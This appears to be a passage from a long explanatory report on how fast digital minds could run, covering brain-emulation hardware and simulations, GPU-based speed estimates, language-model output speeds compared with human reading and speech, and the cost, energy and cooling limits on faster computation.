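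Analogue circuits also differ slightly from one another. Schmidt and colleagues had to add random variation to the software version to make it resemble the hardware. The digital neuroAIx system, by contrast, can repeat a run bit for bit. This difference could matter for copying or backing up an emulation, since a second analogue wafer would probably not behave quite like the first.

It is hard to say how far this approach could go. If every synapse circuit were usable, a network with 100 trillion synapses would fill about 2.3 million of these wafers. At 10,000×, a spike that takes 1 millisecond to arrive in the brain would have to arrive in 100 nanoseconds. A signal moving at half the speed of light travels 15 metres in that time, so a designer would have to pack the wafers very tightly or use long cables only between distant brain regions. But the chips use a manufacturing process from 1999.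 The second generation, with features about a third the size, works on a small scale, and the group is working on larger versions.

### Whole cortices and human-sized networks

Large brain models have mostly been slower than real time. A survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) includes a network of 1.86 billion neurons that used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer and needed 2,482 seconds, or about 41 minutes, for one second of brain time. Recent models are faster, but they differ so much in size and detail that the following figures are not a ranking:

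| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | Up to 32 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 computers in LineShine | Not reported |

The macaque model links small circuits representing 32 areas of the monkey's cortex involved in vision, each a one-square-millimetre patch much like the benchmark. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) gave each area its own GPU because one GPU's memory could not hold two areas. The 32 linked GPUs ran the model at a fifteenth of the brain's speed. In 2018, a single GPU of the same type had run the original benchmark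 at about half the brain's speed. Some of the difference comes from larger patches and different software, but the linked GPUs also had to exchange spikes.

Of the four, the mouse model has by far the most detailed neurons. Researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used data on real cells to reconstruct 86 connected regions of the mouse cortex. They divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, so that electrical signals spread along its branches, and ran the model on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. He thinks the whole brain of a macaque, with about 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. He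 also warned that being able to run a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

Digital Brain has far more neurons, but much simpler ones. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times a second, and 119 seconds at 30. The often-quoted figure of about 120 times slower than real time is the slowest of the three. The 65-second figure is probably fairer, since Golosio and colleagues put the firing rate of cortical neurons at up to about ten spikes a second.

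In other ways, even the 65-fold slowdown makes the system look better than it is. Lu and colleagues used time steps of 1 millisecond, ten times as long as the benchmark's, and each step took 65 milliseconds to compute, 13,000 times as long as a step on neuroAIx. Compared with a much finer time step, the 1-millisecond steps gave errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages after one second, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. Lu and colleagues considered this acceptable for matching brain scans, which recorded one image every 0.8 seconds. The model also has only about 1,000 inputs per neuron in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons.

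Digital Brain started from scans of one of the researchers, but it doesn't copy that person's brain the way an emulation would. The scans showed how much grey matter each small block of brain contained and how strongly the blocks were connected. The software then generated individual neurons and connections at random to fit those figures. Lu and colleagues tuned a smaller version, with 200 million neurons, until its simulated scan resembled the real one. The average correlation between the two was 0.93 at rest but fell to 0.52 during a picture-rating task. Scans like these average over huge numbers of cells, so a good match is little evidence that any particular synapse is accurate.

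In 2026, CerebroSim ran a network with the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses. It used most of LineShine. *LineShine Is Fastest Supercomputer At Over 2 Exaflops* (Tyler August, 2026) describes this machine as the world's fastest supercomputer. Feng and colleagues derived the connections between regions from brain scans, modeled each neuron with the simple leaky integrate-and-fire rule, and held the strength of every synapse fixed. They used the model to compare ordinary resting activity with epilepsy.

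CerebroSim has no published real-time factor. Feng and colleagues report that the main part of the calculation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds as they enlarged the network and the machine together, but they don't report how much brain time it covered. Its speed therefore can't be compared with Digital Brain's. The same whole-brain network ran about 3.8 times as fast on four times as many computers. A half-sized brain gained less from the full machine, because each computer had too little calculation to fill the time spent sending spikes. Adding computers can speed up a large model, but the gains shrink as communication takes up more of the running time.

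Most of the machine's arithmetic power also went unused. CerebroSim sustained 24 million billion calculations a second, about 1% of the peak capacity of its 18,432 computers. This is because a spike is a tiny message that may have to reach thousands of places, and the synapses it affects are scattered through memory. The average message was 357 bytes, whereas supercomputer links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise identify memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits for models of mammal brains.

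A brain simulation can be too large for a machine's memory. Golosio and colleagues ran a random network of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. Based on the memory it used, they estimate that Europe's JUPITER supercomputer, storing each synapse individually, could hold about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of the human cortex. This estimate covers only the network's size, not how fast it would run.

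### What 20,000 AI chips could manage

To estimate roughly how fast a more detailed human brain emulation would run on today's AI chips, suppose it uses 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. Their combined 1.6 million gigabytes would provide about 9 bytes for each of the brain's estimated 170 trillion synapses, which is barely enough. If the synapses also had to store the information needed for learning, the designers would have to leave out many of the weakest ones or buy more GPUs.

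The speed then follows from the work that each GPU has to do in one time step:

1. Dividing 86 billion neurons among 20,000 GPUs gives each one 4.3 million neurons.
2. A moderately detailed neuron with five compartments takes about 345 arithmetic operations per step, so each GPU has about 1.5 billion operations to do.
3. At a peak rate of about 130 trillion operations a second, this takes 11 microseconds.
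4. A step can last 10 microseconds at 10×, which is too short. At 5× it can last 20, which leaves about 9 microseconds for updating synapses and exchanging spikes.

The speedup is therefore about 5× at most. The overhead Senk and colleagues report for GeNN suggests a similar figure, since four program starts would add 10 microseconds to the 11, for a total of 21.

The assumption most likely to make this estimate too optimistic is that the GPUs work at their peak rate. CerebroSim reached about 1% of its machine's peak. A GPU should get closer to its peak when updating neurons, which is more orderly work than delivering spikes, but at a tenth of its peak, each step would take 110 microseconds and the emulation would run slightly slower than a person. The calculation also uses 16-bit numbers. Switching to the more precise 32-bit numbers common in scientific computing would double the computing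 time and reduce the limit to about 4.5× before any communication. If a faithful copy needed hundreds of compartments per neuron, like the mouse model, the work would grow by a factor of dozens.

A simpler neuron model would also make the emulation faster, because it would need fewer operations. With 200,000 GPUs instead of 20,000, each would have a tenth as many neurons and could finish its arithmetic in about 1 microsecond. But starting programs and sending messages would take as long as before, so the emulation would speed up by much less than tenfold.

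Dedicated chips would change the estimate more. They could store each synapse next to the circuit that uses it, update neurons without starting a new program at every step, and send spikes over links designed for tiny messages. neuroAIx already does some of this and is four times faster than the 5× estimate, but it has only about 2,200 neurons per chip. At that density, a human brain would need around 39 million chips. Newer chips would hold more, and Senk and colleagues' projection of 100× suggests that they could also be faster. The 5× limit therefore applies to one design, built from chips intended for other work, rather than to brain emulation in general, though nobody has demonstrated a better design at anything like the scale of a human brain.

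### Missing learning and unknown biology

Almost none of these models learn. Synapse strengths stay fixed in the benchmark, the mouse cortex model and CerebroSim, however long the simulation runs. The BrainScaleS hardware can change its synapses, but the networks in the speed tests did not use this feature. Schmidt and colleagues tested their circuit for stability and found that after a year of biological time its neurons were firing much as they had at the start, as they should in a stable circuit. A person whose brain worked this way could not form lasting memories or learn a language, however much subjective time they had.

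Adding learning would slow the models down, because each synapse would need extra numbers to record its recent activity, and the computer would have to keep updating them. Some of the best memory savings would also be lost. CerebroSim can recreate a synapse from a random-number formula instead of storing it, which cut memory use to about a fifth in a smaller test, but this works only if the synapse never changes. Senk and colleagues expect longer run times for models that learn, and say that even the best simulators cannot yet study the slow changes involved in learning in networks much larger than the benchmark. Analogue hardware may be less affected, because its synapse circuits can track their own activity while the network runs.

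It is also unclear which learning rules to add. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought the biological evidence was too weak to specify its details across a whole brain. Arkhipov says the mouse model also lacks neuromodulators (chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons) and detailed sensory input, and that researchers need much more data on both. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no method has recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons in a brain at once, even in a small animal. Without such recordings, researchers can't easily tell whether a missing detail matters.

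How fast a brain emulation can run depends on how much biological detail it needs to be accurate. If simple neurons and a few learning rules are enough, dedicated hardware could probably run an emulation well above real time. If an accurate copy has to follow chemical reactions inside each synapse, it would need far more computation than today's whole-brain models, and even real time could be difficult. Small animals offer the best chance of finding out how much detail is needed. Complete wiring diagrams already exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and a single GPU can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. Researchers could add details to such a model one at a time and see which ones improve its predictions.

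Work on humans is at a much earlier stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. It reports continuing doubts about whether the model is feasible and how useful it would be. Even if the project succeeds, its model might predict brain recordings without being an emulation.

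## Do AI models that are not copies of brains already outpace people?

AI models already produce text far faster than people do. In late 2026, a standard commercial language model writes about ten times faster than most people read, and a small model on a specialised chip writes nearly 3,000 times faster. It is harder to establish how much sooner a model finishes a whole piece of work. These models are not copies of human brains, although much of the classic writing on fast digital minds assumed that such copies would come first.

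### The order of arrival

Hanson judged from the pace of AI research that when brain emulations ("ems") arrived, other AI would be "less than halfway to human level abilities". His scenario depends on that gap, because it gives ems a long era in which employers have nothing better to hire. AI progress has made this assumption outdated. Language models now write working software, answer expert questions in most fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Meanwhile, nobody has faithfully emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

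Researchers who work on emulation don't expect human brain emulation soon either. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably in the next few decades rather than the next few years. That is optimistic for this field. Schons thinks new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, whereas a 2023 estimate was in the billions.

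A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, and a scan has to show details about 15 nanometres across to pick out the synapses. In one promising method, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about 20 times its normal size, so light microscopes can show the connections. With the most advanced version of this method, one microscope would need roughly 900,000 years to scan a human brain. Existing faster optics could cut this to 16,000 years if engineers can combine them with the same tissue preparation. A one-year scan would then require 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory workers. Advanced AI could trace the neurons in the images almost for free, but the chemical preparation would still take weeks.

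The scan would show how the neurons were connected at one moment. To make the emulation learn, its builders would also need the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Those are hard to observe, because the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so the same synapses can't be scanned again later. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, collects examples of what modellers could miss. In one, an animal learns to avoid a new food if it feels sick a few hours after trying it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Two chemical processes seem to explain this pattern. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one fades after about three hours, the other after about eight. A laboratory that tested the neurons involved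 for only a few seconds at a time would get data that made no sense.

Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Lost sleep, common drugs and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme can all affect how people think or learn. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly at first, then gradually become less like the person it copied.

Its builders would have to test for such errors, but they couldn't go back for a molecule they had failed to record, because the scan destroys the brain. A careful project would therefore finish copying at least one mouse brain before attempting a human one. Even if superintelligent AI did all the design and analysis, the whole sequence would, by a rough estimate, take six months if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year.

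In a passage Byrnes quotes, Hanson argues for an easier route. He says evolution designed the brain to process signals, so the parts that carry them should be fairly isolated from the rest of its biology. Artificial ears and eyes already take advantage of this. Engineers could then copy how each cell responds without knowing what any circuit is for. Byrnes answers with the example of neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in bursts during suckling. After the first key experiments, researchers took another twenty years to explain the bursts, even though they knew exactly what behaviour they were trying to reproduce.

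The roundworm seems to support Byrnes, since its wiring diagram is decades old and still hasn't led to a faithful copy. Schons blames a lack of data. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings cover about half the neurons of an immobilised worm. This record is good evidence that emulation is slow to develop, but only weak evidence that it is impossible. Slow progress is enough to put emulation after human-level AI, unless governments halt other AI research for a long time or somebody spends as much on emulation as firms now spend on AI.

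### Brain-like AI that copies nobody

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that physical limits may still lead engineers to build advanced AI that resembles a brain. Cannell estimates that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy that any machine of its size would need for the same computation. If this is right, engineers who want cheap and capable AI will have to adopt the brain's main design features, such as storing each connection strength where the machine uses it. Cannell expects such an AI would also need something like an upbringing. However, the estimate depends on how precisely synapses work, and if they are less precise than Cannell assumes, there is more room to improve on the brain.

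Cannell also offers a reason why brains are slow. With a fixed amount of energy, a machine can have a huge memory that it reads slowly or a small one that it reads quickly, and a mind that learns over decades needs the huge one. Computers face a similar trade-off. Cannell calculates that a single GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but has less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. Linking 1,000 GPUs to hold the network provides 1,000 times as much arithmetic power as one mind needs at that speed. The simplest way to use that power is to run 1,000 copies side by side, so this kind of hardware is better suited to many minds at ordinary speed than to one very fast mind.

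In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes expects brain-like AI for a different reason: people working towards emulation would first learn enough about the brain's learning algorithms to build an AI that uses them. Somebody would then presumably build it before any emulation was ready.

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could think at human speed on a single gaming GPU. The earlier estimate for an emulation was 20,000 GPUs, but an emulation has to reproduce every neuron of one particular brain, while a brain-like AI needs only the learning method. The main objection is that a gaming GPU has too little memory. At one byte each, 100 trillion synapses would fill 100,000 gigabytes, thousands of times what the GPU holds. Byrnes can be right only if intelligence needs very little of that detail. In that case, plenty of hardware would be left over to run the AI faster,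 and Byrnes imagines it studying a new field for months or years of subjective time in one day of real time.

Byrnes doubts that language models will ever reach this level, but they are the closest existing example of a fast artificial mind, and anyone can time them. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's wings or feathers.

### Why a language model writes one token at a time

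A language model takes in the text so far and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each pass depends on the token picked after the previous one, so an answer of 1,000 tokens normally takes 1,000 passes in a row. When the model reads a question, all the tokens already exist, so it can process them together. A model can therefore read a long document much faster than it can write one.

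A small, quick model can partly get around this by guessing the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. If the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens in the time it would take to produce one. But a wrong guess makes the ones after it unusable, so the method speeds up predictable text more than surprising text.

On ordinary GPUs, the time for each pass depends mainly on how fast the processor can fetch the model's weights, the numbers that store its connection strengths, from separate memory chips. Two H100s together read roughly 7,000 gigabytes a second, so fetching 70 gigabytes of weights once takes about 10 milliseconds, and one user can get at most about 100 tokens a second. At the chips' peak rate, the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the processors are idle for nearly the whole pass.

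A provider can fill the idle time by serving many users at once, because the processors can fetch a weight and apply it to everybody's text before fetching the next. However, each conversation also has its own stored intermediate results, which the machine must read for that user alone. If these take up 1 gigabyte per user, and other delays are small enough to ignore, the example works out as follows:

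| Users at once | Data read in each pass | Time per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 80 GB | 11.4 ms | 88 | 875 |
| 70 | 140 GB | 20 ms | 50 | 3,500 |

Going from one user to 70 on a machine raises throughput 35-fold and halves the speed of every reply. Providers sell tokens, so they have good reason to accept the slower replies. Some also sell faster replies separately. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 normally writes 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed. A provider can offer such a mode by putting fewer users on each machine.

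Chip designers can reduce the delay from fetching weights from memory. Cerebras, a Californian company, makes processors the size of a dinner plate, with fast memory spread among the computing circuits so that the weights travel a shorter distance. The Taalas chip has its weights hardwired, so it doesn't need to fetch them.

### How the speeds compare with people's

Adults typically read silently at about 240 words a minute, speak at about 150 and type at about 40. Language models process text in tokens, and a 2,000-word document is about 3,000 tokens. People therefore read about six tokens a second, speak about four and type one.

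*Claude Fable 5.1*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists 62.2 tokens a second for a leading model that Anthropic released in September 2026. That is a typical speed for a standard service. The fastest result for a very large model is 981 tokens a second, which Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on Cerebras hardware, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). Willison quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark runs at over 1,200 tokens a second.

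| Who or what | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with silent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 1 | 40 | 0.2× |
| Person speaking | 4 | 150 | 0.6× |
| Person reading silently | 6 | 240 | 1× |
| Claude Opus 5, standard service | 52.8 | 2,100 | 9× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2 | 2,500 | 10× |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 39,000 | 160× |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,200 | 48,000 | 200× |
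| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | 680,000 | 2,800× |

The last row is the weakest evidence of fast intelligence, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. Kimi K2.6 is better evidence. Cerebras ran it 6.7 times as fast as the quickest GPU-based cloud service and 23 times as fast as the median, which implies speeds of about 146 and 43 tokens a second for those services. They all ran the same model, so the differences in speed came from the hardware and how each provider used it.

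These ratios are not strict measures of speedup, because a token isn't a fixed amount of thought. People do much of their thinking without words, while many models write out pages of reasoning before they answer. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay on reaction times in AI, cites an estimate that people consciously take in about 10 bits a second, which equals one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024. On that measure, even an ordinary service is dozens of times faster than a person. But the senses deliver about a billion bits a second, and the estimate leaves out the unconscious work of sorting that input.

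Output speed also excludes the wait before a reply begins. The notes to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* define it as the rate at which tokens arrive after the first piece of the reply. In mid-2025, according to *Ultra Instinct*, a typical large model took about half a second to produce its first token, and voice assistants took between half a second and a second to respond after a user stopped talking. The essay estimates that people exchange signals five to ten times a second in natural conversation, and decide where to look or move about ten times a second. A person talking with one of those assistants had to slow down and take turns, even though the assistant could write faster than anyone could read.

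### Finished work

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, publishes a measure called the "time horizon", which is easy to mistake for speed. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a time horizon of 20 hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, but it might spend 20 minutes or two days on each. Moving the model to chips that ran it ten times faster would not change its time horizon unless the test had a deadline. A new model could also have a longer time horizon than the old one but work more slowly.

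To compare speeds, an evaluator has to give the same task to a skilled person and an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools), then time how long each takes to reach the same standard. Games come close to this because both players face the same clock. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen gives the example of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Such programs quickly became superhuman at controlling individual units and could win without especially good strategy, so researchers limited their speed to make the contest more interesting. AlphaStar outpaced people at the part of the game that rewards fast reactions, but this is weak evidence about slower, more thoughtful work.

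Output speeds give a rough idea of how much faster AI models could do office work. Suppose a person takes three hours to write a 2,000-word memo. Claude Fable 5.1 could write the same number of words in 48 seconds, about 220 times faster. If the model first wrote 30,000 tokens of reasoning, the job would take almost nine minutes, and the advantage would fall to about 20-fold. If a person then spent an hour checking the memo, the advantage would fall below threefold. These estimates are based on writing speed and assume that the model's memo is as good as the person's.

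Models can write a lot of text while working out their answers. Claude Fable 5.1 produced 110 million tokens while taking the tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. At 62.2 tokens a second, a single copy running continuously would take about 20 days to write that much. An evaluator can shorten the wait by running many copies on different questions, but this doesn't speed up a single long question. A model that writes faster than another can still finish later if it needs ten times as many tokens to solve the same problem.

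Faster hardware can greatly shorten the time an AI model takes to complete a programming task. In a demonstration that Gwern discusses, a 70-billion-weight Llama model running on Cerebras chips at 1,500 tokens a second completed a programming task in 1.5 seconds. This was 20 times faster than the system it was compared with, which implies that the slower system took about 30 seconds. At 1,500 tokens a second, the model could have written at most 2,250 tokens in that time, or about 1,500 words. A person typing at 40 words a minute would need over half an hour to type that much, not counting time spent thinking or fixing mistakes.

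### How much faster could language models become?

Gwern thinks the time could fall well below 1.5 seconds and lists ten ways to reduce it. Some would reduce how much the model has to write. Existing programming languages suit human programmers, who value tidy, readable code. A language for AI could have an enormous library of ready-made functions and an equally large vocabulary, so that a whole program would fit into a handful of tokens. Engineers could also train the model to reason in a few internal passes instead of writing out its reasoning at length.

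Other changes would shorten each pass. Engineers could remove layers from the network, or merge several into one wide layer, so that fewer steps had to run in sequence. They could run the chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, and design a chip for one model. Gwern quotes the programmer John Carmack, who imagines a tightly packed machine giving off a gigawatt of heat into a swimming pool of circulating coolant. At the extreme, training would turn the model into a single mass of logic gates with no separate layers, which a factory would then make as a chip.

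Gwern would not be surprised if all these changes together cut the time for the task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10, which is roughly how long a virtual-reality headset takes to redraw its scene. Even at 100 milliseconds, a model could write and run a custom program in less time than a message takes to reach a distant computer and return. The 10-millisecond figure is a guess, and nobody has built a system that combines all the changes.

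The fastest version would also lose much of what makes a large model useful. Gwern imagines halving a model a dozen times, which makes it 4,096 times smaller. A model with 70 billion weights would shrink to about 17 million, far too few to store everything the original had learned. Gwern suggests running ten of these small models in parallel and having another pick the best answer. This might match a model ten times the size, but that is still only 170 million weights, about 400 times fewer than the original. It would also help only if the judge could recognise a good answer and the ten models didn't all make the same mistake. A very small model might do one kind of programming well, but it would be a poor replacement for a general assistant.

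The owner of a hardwired model would also need a new chip for every new version. Engineers would find it harder to repair or replace one part of a network that had no separate layers. If the model reasoned internally, people would lose the written steps they can now read and check. Programs in the new language would be hard for non-experts to follow, and Gwern expects people to discard or heavily rewrite them whenever something needs changing.

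Gwern doubts that anyone would often need a complicated program within milliseconds. But the Cerebras result for Kimi K2.6 shows that a large, general model can already run much faster on different hardware, without any of these sacrifices.

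## What does extra speed cost, and when does one fast mind beat many slow ones?

In Hanson's model of emulation costs, a mind that runs twice as fast costs about twice as much per hour of real time, so an hour of thinking costs about the same at any speed. The exceptions are very slow minds, which still take up memory, and very fast ones, which need expensive circuits and a lot of cooling. Between these extremes, an owner can spend the same money on one fast mind or many slow copies, and the better choice depends on the work.

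### The price of an hour of thought

Grace explains Hanson's reasoning with two emulations, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, so she needs about twice as much computing power. But she needs no more memory than he does, because the contents of a mind take up the same space at any speed. As formulas:

cost per wall-clock hour = m + c·s

cost per subjective hour = c + m/s

Here s is the speedup, m is the cost of holding the mind in memory for one wall-clock hour, and c is the cost of the computing for one subjective hour. The second formula is the first divided by s. The table uses invented prices of $1 for m and $100 for c:

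| Speedup | Cost per wall-clock hour | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | $100,001 | $100 |
| 1× | $101 | $101 |
| 0.1× | $11 | $110 |
| 0.01× | $2 | $200 |
| 0.001× | $1.10 | $1,100 |

Slowing this mind from 1× to 0.5× halves the thinking it does per hour and cuts the hourly bill from $101 to $51. Slowing it from 0.001× to 0.0005× also halves its thinking but saves only five cents an hour.

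Memory and computing cost the same when s equals m/c, which is 0.01× in the example. Hanson, in *The Ghosts Of Em*, calls this the "base" speed and treats it as roughly the slowest speed worth running. He bases his estimates of it on 2015 storage and computing prices, and hopes they will hold because the ratio between those prices had changed little in four decades. Even if the base speed is at the top of his range, a millionth of human speed, an em who can no longer earn a living could slow down a millionfold and pay almost a million times less.

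### Why the highest speeds cost more

The cost of extra speed depends on how a builder achieves it. If each processor handles 1,000 neurons one after another, doubling the number of processors leaves each with 500. The mind then runs twice as fast on twice as much hardware, so the cost of a thought stays the same. This works as long as the links between processors are fast enough.

Adding processors stops speeding up the mind once every neuron has its own circuit. From then on, only faster circuits can speed it up, and those cost more per operation. Beyond Hanson's "top cheap speed" of about a million times human speed, running 1% faster raises the cost by more than 1%. The premium keeps rising as the mind approaches the fastest feasible speed, which Hanson guesses is about a billion times human speed.

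Hanson assumes that most of a faster mind's extra speed comes from using more chips. Some readers object that processors become less efficient the faster they run, so a mind at 1,000× should cost far more than 1,000 times as much. That would be true if the builder got all the extra speed by raising the clock rate of the same chips.

### Energy and heat

A chip stores a 1 or a 0 as a high or low voltage. Switching between them moves electric charge into or out of a tiny region of the circuit, and in an ordinary chip the energy this takes ends up as heat. At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock rate doubles the power the chip draws, but each operation still uses the same energy.

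Chips often can't double their clock rate at a fixed voltage, because the charge needs time to move. A higher voltage moves it faster. Engineers use this approximation:

maximum clock rate ∝ (V − Vt)² ÷ V

V is the supply voltage, and Vt is the threshold at which a transistor starts to conduct. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell gives typical values of about 1 volt and 0.5 volts. Raising the supply to 1.2 volts would allow a 63% higher clock rate. But energy per switch grows with the square of the voltage, so each switch would use 44% more energy, and the chip would draw about 2.4 times as much power. A builder who can still add processors would usually do so instead of raising the voltage.

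Ordinary computing also has a minimum energy requirement. In 1961, physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off at least a certain amount of heat for every bit it erases. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of adding 2 and 2. The answer, 4, doesn't show whether the inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3, so a computer that keeps only the answer has lost information. In 1973, Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this loss. A "reversible" computer can run a calculation forwards, save the result, then run the calculation backwards, which clears its memory without erasing anything.

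A reversible computer still gives off some heat, because changing a voltage warms the wire, and faster changes warm it more. The energy lost is usually thought to be proportional to speed, according to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*, which also describes a proposed way around that rule.

Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, expects ordinary chips to reach Landauer's minimum around 2035, after which only reversible designs could cut energy use further. He then works out how fast an owner should run each processor. If a processor runs at speed g, it does g operations per unit of time. Renting the hardware costs p. Energy and cooling cost q·g², because the processor does g operations and each uses energy in proportion to g. Dividing the total by the number of operations gives:

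cost per operation = p/g + q·g

The cost per operation is lowest when the owner spends half the budget on hardware and half on energy and cooling. Each operation costs 25% more at twice the cheapest speed, and about five times as much at ten times that speed. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, described the same relationship to FirstPrinciples, saying that halving the clock rate cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same work on half the power.

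Reversible hardware could therefore make thinking cheaper while lowering the top cheap speed. Suppose the cheapest reversible circuits ran 1,000 times slower than the circuits Hanson assumed when he estimated a top cheap speed of a million times human speed. If each neuron already had its own circuit, the mind would reach only 1,000× before its owner had to pay extra for speed. The mind might still run faster than that for short periods, since hardware takes time to heat up. Hanson expects ems on reversible hardware to vary their speed temporarily.

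None of this describes computing today. An H100 GPU draws about 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 7 cents an hour, less than 4% of a rental price of $2 an hour. Reversible chips are also at an early stage. Vaire's Ice River test chip used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told the magazine that the gradual voltage changes make reversible computing slow, and that packing chips more densely to compensate raises the cost. Peddie reports in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* that Vaire's early chips are proofs of concept, not commercial products.

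### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Landauer's principle applies to brains too. A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10 billion trillion bits a second, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*. Cannell believes the brain needs most of that number for the thinking it does, but this is disputed.

Cannell then calculates how speed would affect the power bill, taking the brain's power as 10 watts. An equally efficient electronic copy would draw 10 watts at the brain's own speed, 10 kilowatts at 1,000 times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the last two machines would cost $1 and $1,000 an hour to power. In both cases, the electricity for as much thinking as a brain does in an hour would cost a tenth of a cent. Even if Cannell is right about the brain, energy prices would not stop anyone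 from running a mind at 1,000×.

Getting rid of the heat is more difficult. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized machine giving off 10 megawatts would be hotter than the surface of the sun, but this assumes that it loses heat only by radiation. Critics pointed out that real chips and brains pass their heat to a coolant. About 24 litres of water a second, warmed from freezing to boiling, would carry away 10 megawatts. The designer would still have to bring the water close to every circuit, and spreading the circuits out to make room for pipes would lengthen the signal paths and slow the mind.

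Other critics dispute the efficiency claim itself. The blogger DaemonicSigil argues in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that Cannell has confused engineering limits with physical ones. Storing a bit reliably takes far more energy than Landauer's minimum, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell estimates that one multiplication at the precision of a strong synapse takes about 6,000 electronvolts, while DaemonicSigil puts the physical minimum for a digital version at less than a third of an electronvolt. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any.

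Cannell replied that the claim covers only conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should have said so whenever he made it. With that restriction, the claim is easier to defend but is a much weaker limit on what future engineers could do.

The argument led to a small prize contest for technical criticism of Cannell's essay. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners, among them Byrnes and Erdil. Much of the criticism concerned wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each losing energy as it copies a bit to the next. Byrnes replied that raising the voltage at one end of a short wire raises it along the whole wire almost at once, so nothing is being copied along it.

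Another entry tested the idea on a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable. By its author's calculation, the cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules that Cannell treats as a practical minimum. This suggests that the minimum is not a law of physics, though it doesn't show that chip wires could do as well, because a thick cable can't be used inside a chip. The organiser, who had been sympathetic to Cannell and judged the entries as a layman, became "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

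The dispute hardly matters for the speed of the first emulations. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier estimate would draw 14 megawatts and reach at most 5×, or 2.8 megawatts per unit of speedup. That is 280,000 times Cannell's 10 watts, so engineers could improve efficiency enormously before nearing his limit. It matters more for a mind at 1,000,000×. If the critics are right, such a mind might need much less than 10 megawatts of cooling, and its builders could pack its hardware more tightly.

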